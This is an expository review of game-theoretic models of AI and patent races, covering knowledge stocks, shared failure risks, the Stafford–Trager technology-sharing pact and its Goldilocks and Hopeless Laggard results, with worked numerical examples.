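# Models of technology races with accumulating knowledge, deployment risks and spillovers

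## What these models contain

In a technology race, several parties, usually companies or states, each try to reach some advance before the others. Economists began to model such races mathematically in the 1970s, with patents in mind. Newer models are often about artificial intelligence (AI), and they add two things that the patent models mostly left out. The first is that new technology can go wrong in ways that hurt every competitor, including those who had no part in building it. The second is that competitors learn from one another, because they publish, copy, leak and sometimes deliberately hand over discoveries.

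*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two rivals, with random progress, lasting stocks of knowledge, choices throughout the race and accidents that affect everyone. Stafford and Trager knew of no earlier model, in any discipline, that combined these features. Their model also lets the rivals share results.

### The parts of a race

In a race between two AI developers, one might have made twelve discoveries and the other nine. Earlier discoveries help with later ones. Each developer's number of discoveries is its knowledge stock, which carries over from one period to the next. The developer with twelve is the leader, the one with nine is the laggard, and the difference of three is the gap. The two stocks together are the state of the race, which summarizes everything about the past that is still relevant to the future.

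Besides the state, a model needs a rule by which the state changes, a set of choices, payoffs, and a condition that ends the race. In the model of Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, each part takes about a line. Two firms compete to make one discovery. A firm's knowledge stock $z$ follows the rule

$$\dot z = u - \delta z,$$

where $\dot z$ is the speed at which the stock changes, $u$ is the firm's current research effort and $\delta$ is the rate at which it forgets, for instance because staff leave. Effort is the only choice. The firm's chance of making the discovery, per unit of time, is

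$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi},$$

so it depends on what the firm is doing now (through $\lambda$) and on what it did before (through $\gamma$, with $\psi$ setting how quickly extra knowledge pays off). Effort costs money, and the cost climbs faster than the effort does. The race ends when one firm makes the discovery. That firm gets a patent, and the other gets nothing, or a smaller sum if it can imitate.

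A firm in this model has two reasons to spend. Its effort might produce the discovery now, and if not, it still adds to a stock of knowledge that will help later. If $\gamma$ is zero, the second reason disappears, and there is no need to track who is ahead.

Modellers predict what the players will do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Predicting an equilibrium doesn't mean recommending it. Every player may be worse off in it than under some other arrangement, and this is often the main problem in dangerous races.

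### Hazard and discounting

The quantity $h$ above is a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In patent races the event is a discovery, while in models of dangerous technology it is usually a disaster, which ends the game and harms every player.

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability that the disaster happens within that period is $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard rate of 2% a year for 25 years gives $H = 0.5$ and a disaster probability of about 39%. The probability is below 50% because the hazard in year 20, for example, only matters if the disaster didn't happen in the first 19 years.

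Players also discount, giving less weight to payoffs that arrive later. At a discount rate $r$, a payoff $t$ years away counts for $e^{-rt}$ of its face value. A player collects that payoff only if no disaster comes first, so models such as the one in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) multiply this weight by the probability of no disaster, $e^{-H}$, to get $e^{-rt-H}$. A constant 2% hazard on top of a 5% discount rate therefore has the same effect on the value of distant profits as a 7% discount rate. Unlike the discount rate, the hazard can rise or fall with what rivals do.

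### Patent races, with and without a lead

In the early models of patent races, no firm ever takes a lead. In *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays once, at the start, for a random completion date. A firm whose rate of discovery is $h$ has finished by time $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-ht}$, and the first to finish wins the prize. Each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the discovery still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. In *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), firms instead bear a running cost until one of them wins, and more rivals then make each firm spend more. The timing of payments can reverse the result, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single model of this kind.

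Both models use the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a firm that has done research for ten years has the same chance of success next month as a newcomer that spends the same amount. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this is not really a race, since no firm can pull ahead.

In the first model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both continue to the end. Both firms gain experience at the same speed, so if firm one starts slightly earlier, it is the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against an active rival. From then on, firm two can't drive it out and would lose money by continuing, so it has to quit. Both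 firms can work this out in advance, so firm two quits at the beginning, however small the head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount.

Firm two gives up because it can never become the favourite, even though it could have won by luck and its odds may have been nearly even. When the same economists split the research into two stages, the follower could leapfrog its rival by getting lucky and finishing the first stage first. For some parameter values, the two firms then compete, at least for a while.

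Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something close to preemption in a race without chance. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and competition affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, made progress random and found a milder form of discouragement, in which the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

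The two-stage race of Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, is small enough to show where this pattern comes from. They solve it backward, starting from the situation in which both firms have finished stage one. For illustration, take a prize of 1, a running cost of $p^2/2$ for a success rate of $p$, no fixed cost and no discounting. Their equations then have this solution:

| Situation | Success rate each firm chooses | Value of being in that position |
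|---|---|---|
| Both in stage two | 0.67 each | 0.33 each |
| One firm ahead | leader 0.38, laggard 0.25 | leader 0.62, laggard 0.08 |
| Both in stage one | 0.36 each | 0.26 each |

With this cost function, a firm's effort equals the amount by which its next success would raise the value of its position. The laggard's next success would raise that value from 0.08 to 0.33, a gain of 0.25, and the firm would still be one stage from the prize. When both firms are in stage two, a success takes a firm from 0.33 to 1, a gain of 0.67, so both work much harder than the laggard does. If staying active carries a fixed cost, the laggard may drop out.

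In Doraszelski's model, by contrast, a firm tends to ease off as its stock of knowledge grows, because its past effort still contributes to its chance of success, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. He thought this fitted cases like the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. But if knowledge brings increasing returns, the follower may work less than the leader early in the race. So accumulated knowledge clearly affects how firms behave, but whether the laggard gives up or works harder depends on what that knowledge does for the firm that holds it, and not only on the gap between the rivals.

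### Two things that spread

In all of these patent races, the most a rival can do to harm a player is win the prize. In models of dangerous technology, players can also affect each other in other ways, and writers sometimes use "spillover" for two quite different effects.

A knowledge spillover is a discovery by one player that raises the knowledge of others. Grossman and Shapiro already included a version of this by examining when a leader would license its first-stage result to the follower. Shared harm, which economists call a negative externality, is damage that one player's research or deployment does to all players. One of Stafford and Trager's examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms drove rapid selling that briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars of wealth, much of it belonging to people who had nothing to do with the algorithms.

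Taken separately, knowledge spillovers and harm spillovers distort incentives in opposite directions. A firm whose discoveries help its rivals has reason to do too little research, because it pays for all of it and keeps only part of the benefit. If its accidents also hurt rivals, that gives it reason to do too much, since it keeps the gains from haste but bears only part of the damage. In practice the two effects can be hard to separate. As Stafford and Trager point out, a leader that shares technology it has already tested also spares the laggard from repeating its mistakes, so sharing more knowledge can reduce the harm to both. But a leader could also give a careless rival something that the rival could not have built alone.

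Modellers also have to decide where the harm comes from and how bad it is. It may come from deployment, which means using a technology rather than just knowing how to build it, or as early as development. In Stafford and Trager's model, players suffer failures, which are unintended consequences that harm both sides but don't end the race, while other models include only disasters.

### Races that happen all at once

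The best-known model of a race with a shared danger has no knowledge stocks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

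A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, another team's success is as bad to a team as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and when $\mu$ is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning, as opposed to letting an equally careful rival win, is worth $se$. Against that gain of $\varepsilon se/\mu$ stands the extra risk in the one case out of $n$ in which the team would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, so the probability of disaster is

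$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever $\mu$ is smaller than $en$, and zero otherwise. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halve the enmity between the two teams and the danger vanishes.

The three researchers were surprised to find that information about capability increases the danger. In the same two-team case, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams'. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead. The model doesn't cover whether rivals can check each other's precautions.

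*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between safety and speed, and more speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of doom given that AGI arrives goes up.

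Their most striking result is that in markets beyond a critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the same critical size, and in markets with few firms extra resources can improve safety.

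Both models are static. Each player in effect decides once, and cannot fall behind, catch up, pause, or respond to a rival's pause. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries to build trust, but their equations don't include discoveries passing from one player to another. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm which convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down as well. What could make such a commitment convincing depends on what happens to a firm that breaks it, and studying that requires a model that includes a later date.

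### Threats, and whether players can use them

Punishment strategies are the standard route to cooperation in repeated games, in which players face the same situation over and over. Suppose that two rivals agree to hold back, and each threatens to race for ever if the other races once. Restraint is worth 3 a year to each. A player who breaks the pact gets 5 in the first year and, once both are racing, 2 in every year after that. Breaking it therefore gains 2 now and loses 1 in every later year. Restraint is the better choice only if players value a payoff next year at least two thirds as much as the same payoff this year, so impatient rivals can't keep the pact.

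The threat must also be one that the player would carry out. A threat to race forever meets this requirement if racing is the best reply to a rival who races. Fudenberg and colleagues imposed the same requirement on their patent races, where a trailing firm could otherwise scare off the leader by vowing to continue at any cost.

Stafford and Trager criticize earlier repeated-game models of arms races for having no stocks of arms or knowledge that last from one period to the next. In a technology race, a player who cheats for a year ends up with a larger knowledge stock, and the punishment may then hurt less than it would have at the start.

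Many models that do have stocks use a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which choices depend only on the current state and not on past behaviour. Doraszelski's firms, for example, set their effort based only on the two knowledge stocks. The restriction keeps a model tractable and isolates the incentives that come from the players' current positions. It also rules out the warning in the example above, because a player can respond to a rival's larger stock but not to the fact that the rival got it by breaking a promise. If two players hold back in a Markov-perfect equilibrium, they do so because of their current positions, not because they fear being punished for breaking a promise. Stafford and Trager wanted to study agreements that the parties enforce themselves, so they let their players respond to past behaviour.

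## A race with random discoveries and shared failures

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states accumulate knowledge in one area of AI, where each discovery builds on the one before. A state or its companies may do the research, provided that the state can keep the companies' technology from its rival, for instance through export controls. The race ends when a state reaches the unknown level of knowledge at which it discovers transformative AI (TAI). Stafford and Trager use this term loosely, for any breakthrough that changes the strategic situation.

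### One period of the race

At the start of each period, both players decide whether to research, which costs 1. Each player that researches makes a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure with probability φ. These events are independent. Both players see the results. If a player has passed the highest level anyone had reached before, the new level is TAI with probability θ. If the race continues, the player with more knowledge can then give the other any number of its extra discoveries.

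The table lists the symbols, with values from one of Stafford and Trager's examples. Some of the letters had different meanings in Doraszelski's model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| λφ | each player's loss from a failure (λ) times the chance of one (φ) | 0.25 |
| θ | chance that a discovery at the frontier is TAI | 0.1 |
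| α | total benefit per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | winner's gain per period after TAI | 1 |
| κ | loser's loss per period after TAI | 4 |
| δ | weight of a payoff one period later, relative to now | 0.95 |

Failures happen when somebody first deploys a prototype. The harm might come from an accident, misuse by others, or a change in military incentives that makes war more likely. Only failures that hurt both players count towards λ, because the research cost of 1 already includes failures that hurt only the researcher. Knowledge that the leader shares carries no risk of failure.

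The chance θ is the same for every new discovery at the frontier, so the players never learn that TAI is near. Only the gap between them affects what they do next, so they face the same choices at levels 50 and 48 as at levels 5 and 3. Stafford and Trager assume a constant chance to keep the model tractable, but they also think it is realistic for now, because nobody knows what TAI requires. They use the assumption to explain why information about rivals was so harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a team can know exactly what it must do to beat the others, and doing slightly more wins everything.

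### What the players gain and lose

A player's payoff in each period depends on the knowledge it had when the period began. Each player gets α/2 for every unit that both have, and the leader gets α for every unit that only it has. If the leader has 5 units, the laggard has 3 and α is 0.9, the laggard gets 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. The leader gets the same 1.35 plus 2 × 0.9, or 3.15.

These benefits last forever, even after the race ends. Starting in the period after TAI arrives, the winner also gets τ in every period and the other player loses κ. If both players reach TAI at once, each is equally likely to be the winner.

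Stafford and Trager included both kinds of reward because they think AI resembles two kinds of arms race. One more ship changes little for a navy that already has a hundred, while a state building its first nuclear weapon gains almost nothing until the last step, which gives it a large advantage. They expect AI to bring useful advances along the way as well as a large jump at the end.

Suppose the leader is at level 5 and the laggard at level 3, both research, and the leader makes a discovery while the laggard causes a failure. If φ is 0.1 and λ is 2.5, the leader's payoff for the period is 3.15 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.35 and the laggard's is −2.15. The leader's sixth discovery has a 10% chance of being TAI. If it isn't, and the leader shares nothing, the next period begins at levels 6 and 3, with payoffs of 4.05 and 1.35 before any new deductions. If the leader gives away one old discovery, the payoffs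 become 3.60 and 1.80. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

The same is true if the laggard makes the discovery itself. The two players' payoffs from knowledge always add up to α times the leader's stock, so a laggard that moves from 3 to 4 takes 0.45 a period from the leader and adds nothing to the total. Each period of its research lowers their combined payoff by 1.5 on average, with 1 coming from the research and 0.25 per player from possible failures. TAI also lowers the total in this example, since the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4.

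### Races without a pact

If neither player responds to what the other did in the past, a leader has no reason to share, because sharing costs it money and brings its rival closer. The only choice left is whether to research. Stafford and Trager find three equilibria of this kind, at least one of which exists for any parameter values. In a Perpetual Race, both players research until one finds TAI. In a Limited Race, a player that falls far enough behind drops out for good. In the third, neither player ever researches. These equilibria also matter for agreements, because the players return to them when an agreement breaks down.

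A laggard can't find TAI at a level that the leader has already passed, so it has to draw level before it can win. In a Perpetual Race with the example values, the model's rules imply the following chances:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of reaching TAI first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% |

Each additional unit of gap multiplies the laggard's chance by about 0.69. The leader isn't safe with a lead of two or three units, but if the lead is ten, the laggard would need to be very lucky.

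It may nevertheless keep researching, because old discoveries are still worth having. The condition for this is short enough to derive from the model's rules; the derivation and the numbers here are a reconstruction, not a quotation from Stafford and Trager. Take a laggard so far behind that its chance of winning is practically zero. If it researches for one period, it makes a discovery with probability ν. That discovery is worth α/2 in every period from the next one onwards, and the sum of those payoffs, discounted to the present, is (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ). The laggard pays 1 for the research and expects to lose λφ from its own failures. It therefore researches if

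$$\nu\,\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > 1+\lambda\varphi.$$

With δ = 0.95, the factor δ/(1 − δ) is 19, so the left-hand side is 0.4 × 19 × α/2 = 3.8α. The right-hand side is 1.25, so the threshold for α is 1.25/3.8, or about 0.33. With α = 0.9, as in the example, the hopeless laggard expects to gain 3.42 from each period of research, well above its cost, so the race is perpetual.

The TAI payoffs τ and κ don't appear in this condition because a laggard that is certain to lose will lose whether or not it researches. Raising the stakes of TAI therefore can't keep it in the race, but greater patience can. If δ were 0.9 instead of 0.95, the threshold would rise to about 0.69. The condition includes only the laggard's own share of the failure cost, although the leader suffers just as much from the laggard's failures.

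Below the threshold, a laggard may still research while it is close enough to have a real chance at TAI, which produces a Limited Race. Stafford and Trager show that such a threshold always exists, and that a Perpetual Race is an equilibrium above it and a Limited Race is an equilibrium below it.

For neither player to research at all, the benefits must be much smaller. A leader whose rival is inactive gets the full α from a discovery, plus a chance θ of winning τ. It stays inactive only if

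$$\nu\,(\alpha+\theta\tau)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \le 1+\lambda\varphi,$$

which in the example means an α of no more than about 0.06. Even then, peace depends on what each player expects of the other. The loss κ is missing from this condition because an inactive rival can't reach TAI. Once a player expects its rival to research, it has to reckon with κ, and may start researching in self-defence.

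### How the model treats danger

In this model, a discovery brings a gain in every later period, while a failure causes a single loss of λ. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today, whereas a one-off loss of 1 today subtracts only 1. Past failures do not affect a state's position, apart from the losses it has already taken.

Real failures may do lasting damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust, can build up and weaken markets and political institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The model leaves out lasting damage, and including it can change who races. If half of the damage from each failure recurred in every later period, the distant laggard's expected cost of research would rise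 from 1.25 to about 3.63, and the threshold for α from 0.33 to 0.95. In the example with α = 0.9, that laggard would quit. Treating failures as one-off damage therefore probably makes a race look less harmful than it is, and restraint less attractive to the players. This reasoning assumes that players foresee the lasting damage. If it builds up unnoticed, as in Kasirzadeh's boiling-frog scenario, they could race just as hard and suffer more.

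The model also fixes the chance of failure at the same level for a leader at the frontier and a laggard repeating old work, however close the race is. Yet a laggard might learn from the leader's visible accidents even if the leader shares nothing. If the laggard's research caused no failures at all, the threshold for α would fall to 0.26. The laggard would race more readily, and the leader would have less reason to want it out of the race. So if old discoveries are safer to repeat, the model overstates what both sides gain when the laggard stops.

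More advanced technology could instead be more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard of a disaster rises as the most advanced firm's capability moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. If danger grows this way, most of it comes from the leader, and removing the laggard achieves less than Stafford and Trager's equations imply.

A close race may also make both sides careless. Stafford and Trager's model leaves out spending on safety, so a second researcher adds failures of its own but doesn't make the first any less careful. Stafford and Trager note that a deal that kept one player from competing would also ease the pressure to cut corners. Leaving out this pressure probably makes the model understate both the danger of racing and the benefit of stopping it.

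In the model, players risk failure in each period of research, whether or not they discover anything. With the example values, a lone leader needs ten discoveries on average to find TAI. This takes 25 periods, and each player's expected loss from failures is 6.25 before discounting. If discoveries came twice as fast, the search would take half as long and the expected loss would halve, even though no discovery had become safer. If every discovery carried its own risk instead, the expected number of failures would be the same at either speed. The model therefore probably makes fast research look safer than it is.

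States in the model also can't separate research from deployment. They can't study a technology for five years before using it, or use only the parts they understand well. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) made deployment a separate choice, with less risk for a player whose knowledge is well ahead of what it deploys. If laboratories can learn without deploying, research itself is less dangerous than the Stafford–Trager model suggests, and forbidding it prevents less harm. An extension of that model does let a laggard research in secret and hold back what it finds, but the laggard's tests can still cause failures.

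Combining the two choices also makes a pause look very effective, because a player stops causing failures as soon as it stops researching, even though it keeps all the technology it has built. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. The failures in Stafford and Trager's model are transition risk, as is the hazard in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping eliminates all future danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they assume state risk instead, so a technology too advanced for current safety methods remains dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up.

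If state risk is important, a halt can be the more dangerous choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The immediate risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In a later version (2025), they object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, because if risky technology already exists, further progress may bring solutions sooner. Their argument concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that a race in one dangerous field makes anyone safer. But it does suggest that Stafford and Trager's model overstates how much ending research protects a player.

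Finally, TAI can't cause a disaster in this model. Although the loser suffers, the winner always gains. Many other models, including that of Armstrong and colleagues, treat such a disaster as the main danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races and wins avoids catastrophe with a probability of only 0.85. Trager later worked on a model of this type in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), where the military technology at the end of the race can cause a disaster that affects every state. The danger might also grow after TAI arrives. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction rises with the faster economic growth that TAI brings.

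Adding such a disaster may make the players more cautious, depending on whether they can prevent TAI by holding back. Suppose TAI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player 20 a period in place of the usual τ and κ. With the example values, the winner's expected payoff from TAI falls from 1 to −2.15 a period, and the loser's from −4 to −6.4. Both would now prefer that TAI never arrived. But winning is still better than losing by 4.25 a period, and would be by the same amount if the disaster cost 200. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a catastrophe that hits both sides equally cancels out of the conditions that determine when they race, so even an enormous one need not deter them.

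Once a leader has no active rival, TAI arrives only if the leader continues. The prospect of a large enough disaster would give it a reason to stop, which it never has in the original model as long as ordinary research is worthwhile. Leaving out the disaster therefore probably affects what a lone leader does more than how hard close rivals race. The omission also makes an agreement that removes only the laggard look safer than it may be, since the leader can still build TAI.

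## When sharing knowledge can stop a race

Without an agreement, the leader never shares knowledge. Stafford and Trager show that when each player responds to what the other has done, the leader can share knowledge with the laggard in exchange for its staying out of the race. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states offered help with civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

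### The pact

Suppose the leader has made twelve discoveries and the laggard nine. Under the technology-sharing pact, the laggard stops researching. When the leader makes its thirteenth discovery, it gives the laggard the tenth, so the gap stays at three. But if the leader's new discovery turns out to be TAI, it hands over nothing.

If the leader makes any other discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, both players permanently return to the race they would have run without a pact. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

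With the example values from the previous section, the laggard's own research would yield a discovery with probability 0.4 in each period. Under the pact, it receives one with probability 0.36, since a tenth of the leader's discoveries are TAI. The laggard therefore loses little ordinary knowledge, and it saves the research cost of 1 and an expected loss of 0.25 from its own failures. Its main loss is the chance of reaching TAI first. The leader is certain to win and no longer suffers from the laggard's failures. The units it hands over carry no risk, so only the leader causes failures.

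Part of this logic is familiar from the economics of patents. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) explains that firms license their technology to rivals partly to eliminate inefficient research spending. In a dangerous race, the laggard's duplicated research also harms the leader, which gives the leader another reason to pay for it to stop.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

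A large lead can make a race harder to stop. In the example, with α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, Stafford and Trager find that the pact works only when the gap is exactly two. At a gap of one the laggard would rather race, and at three or more the leader would rather stop sharing.

The amounts in this table are reconstructed from the model's rules and reproduce that pattern. They are present values, in units of the cost of one period's research. The laggard decides at the start of a period, and the leader decides just after a discovery, when it owes a unit.

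| Gap | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.1 | laggard |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | nobody |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | leader |
| 10 | 10.2 | −2.1 | leader |

A laggard that is one discovery behind would reach TAI first about 35% of the time, and it won't give up that chance in exchange for a supply of old discoveries. At a gap of two its chance is 24%, and it accepts the exchange. The leader, by contrast, becomes less willing to share as the gap grows. If it withholds a unit at a gap of two, the race starts at a gap of three and it loses TAI about 17% of the time, which is enough risk to make it share. If it withholds at a gap of three, the risk is only about 12%, so it withholds.

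But why does a leader with no fear of losing want to break the pact at all, when doing so brings back the laggard's failures? Stafford and Trager explain the reason in words, and their rules are simple enough to put numbers on it. Take a leader so far ahead that it is certain to win. Withholding one unit saves it α/2 in every later period, which is worth

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} = 0.45 \times 19 = 8.55.$$

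The race that follows has two costs for this leader. First, the laggard's failures cost it an expected 0.25 per period until TAI arrives. TAI has a 4% chance of arriving in each period, so these losses have a present value of

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.95}{1 - 0.95 \times 0.96} \approx 2.70.$$

Second, the laggard now makes its own discoveries. Over the 25 periods that TAI takes on average, it finds ten units, compared with the nine it would have received under the pact. The extra unit lowers the leader's payoff by another 3.69 in present value. Breaking the pact therefore gains the leader 8.55 − 2.70 − 3.69, or about 2.2. Only the danger of losing TAI can outweigh that gain, and this leader faces no such danger.

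A distant leader breaks the pact if one unit of knowledge is worth more to it per period (α/2, or 0.45 here) than the failures it avoids (λφ, or 0.25 here).

### The two propositions

Stafford and Trager call the intuitive pattern, in which a large enough gap prevents a race, the Hopeless Laggard effect. Their Proposition 1 states that if and only if α, the benefit of each ordinary discovery, is at or below a threshold α\*, every large enough gap has an equilibrium in which the laggard never researches.

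This can happen in two ways. If α is low enough (below about 0.33 in the example), a distant laggard gives up without being paid. If α is somewhat higher, the laggard would race, but the leader prefers to pay it because the laggard's failures would do so much harm. By the comparison above, this holds up to α = 2λφ, which makes α\* 0.5 in the example. The second range disappears if failures do little harm or discoveries are slow, because the leader is then willing to pay only at values of α where a distant laggard would give up anyway.

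Above α\*, a large gap leads to a Perpetual Race. Proposition 2 describes when a medium gap can still prevent one, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. It gives four conditions:

- Discoveries are frequent enough (high ν).
- The benefit α lies in a middle range that starts at α\* or above.
- Each discovery is unlikely enough to be TAI (low θ).
- The stakes of TAI, τ + κ, are high enough.

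The pact is then an equilibrium within a range of gaps, and outside that range the players race until one of them finds TAI. The conditions are sufficient, but the effect might also occur without them. Stafford and Trager prove the first proposition but derive the second partly from numerical computation.

Research on ordinary innovation supports the upper edge of the range. Erkal and Minehart (2007), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, study two firms that must complete the same series of steps and can license finished steps to each other. They find that the incentive to share grows as the gap between the firms shrinks and, if the laggard would never drop out, falls steadily as the project nears completion. This decline can't occur in Stafford and Trager's model, because the players never learn that TAI is near. Real rivals might learn it, and a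 pact that had held for years could then fail shortly before TAI, when the danger is greatest.

Bas and Coe conclude that deals to stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons are most likely when its programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and least likely in between. This is almost the reverse of Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks result. However, the deals Bas and Coe study depend on the threat of sanctions or attack, and a state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one. In Stafford and Trager's model, nobody can use force and the terms never improve, so the laggard has no reason to hold out. The Goldilocks result may therefore not carry over to rivals who can threaten each other.

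### Why higher stakes can help

The fourth condition makes sense because a bigger prize increases the leader's fear of a race, even though it also makes the laggard keener to race.

When κ falls from 4 to 1, losing TAI is much less painful, and the laggard would accept the pact even at a gap of one, where it gains about 2.5. But the leader also has less to fear, and it loses about 1.2 by keeping the pact at a gap of one and more at wider gaps, so the pact doesn't work at any gap.

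Higher stakes push both limits outwards. The laggard needs to be further behind before it will give up its chance, and the leader keeps paying at gaps where it previously would have stopped. There is always some gap at which the laggard prefers the pact, so what matters is whether the leader is still willing to pay when the gap is that wide. Solving the example for other values of κ gives:

| Cost of losing TAI (κ) | Gaps at which the pact works |
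|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | none |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 and 4 |

From about κ = 3 upwards, at least one gap always works. No gap works at κ = 2.5 because knowledge comes in whole units, and a gap of one is too small for the laggard while a gap of two is too large for the leader. Stafford and Trager warn that the cases in which a gap of one is enough may be an artefact of using whole units.

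So higher stakes do not always help. When two rivals are two discoveries apart, raising κ from 1 to 4 makes a pact possible, but raising it to 10 makes it impossible again. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about sharing, that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs. The conclusions probably differ because Stafford and Trager's leader shares in return for its rival's exit from the race, which becomes more valuable as the prize grows. A firm that publishes a breakthrough while its rival keeps racing gets no such benefit.

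### A cheaper pact

The pact fails at wide gaps because the leader would have to give up too much, even though there is still something to gain from it. At a gap of ten, the laggard would gain 10.2 from the pact and the leader would lose only 2.1. This suggests looking for a version in which the leader gives up a little less.

Suppose the leader hands over a unit after nine out of ten discoveries on average, and a lottery that both sides can see decides which discoveries it may keep. Everything else stays the same. By the same method as before, the leader now gains 2.8 from keeping the pact at a gap of three, and at least 1.1 at any wider gap. The laggard gains at least 2.2 at all of these gaps. The gap will occasionally grow, but the pact works at every wider gap too, so in this example the Goldilocks range no longer has an upper edge.

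This doesn't contradict the propositions, which compare unit-for-unit sharing with the races that occur without it. Stafford and Trager also say that other sharing strategies may be preferable. But it does change the practical lesson, because a leader far ahead may still have good reason to share even if it has little reason to share unit for unit. The lower edge is harder to remove, because a close laggard wants a chance at TAI, and a leader that offers it less makes matters worse.

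### Paying in cash

If the difficulty is setting how much the leader gives the laggard, money seems better than knowledge, since the leader can pay any amount. Money also has a safety advantage, because a laggard paid in money falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries and so becomes less able to rejoin the race if something unexpected makes it want to leave the deal.

That same advantage can destroy the agreement. Suppose ordinary discoveries are worth so little that a laggard gives up once it is six behind. When the gap reaches six, the leader can stop paying, because the laggard won't race anyway. At a gap of five, the laggard knows the payments will end with the leader's next discovery, so it does better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader knows this, so it won't pay at five to postpone a race that is coming regardless. The payments therefore end at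 five, and the same reasoning applies at four, and so on back to the start. Stafford and Trager find that in such cases the players never make the deal.

This problem is worse when discoveries come quickly. If ν is 0.4, the gap grows every two and a half periods on average, so the payments are always close to ending. If ν is 0.02, it grows every 50 periods on average, and a laggard may accept money for that long even if it knows the payments will stop. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap never grows. The laggard's threat to race stays as strong as it was at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager accordingly find that sharing works and cash fails when discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off.

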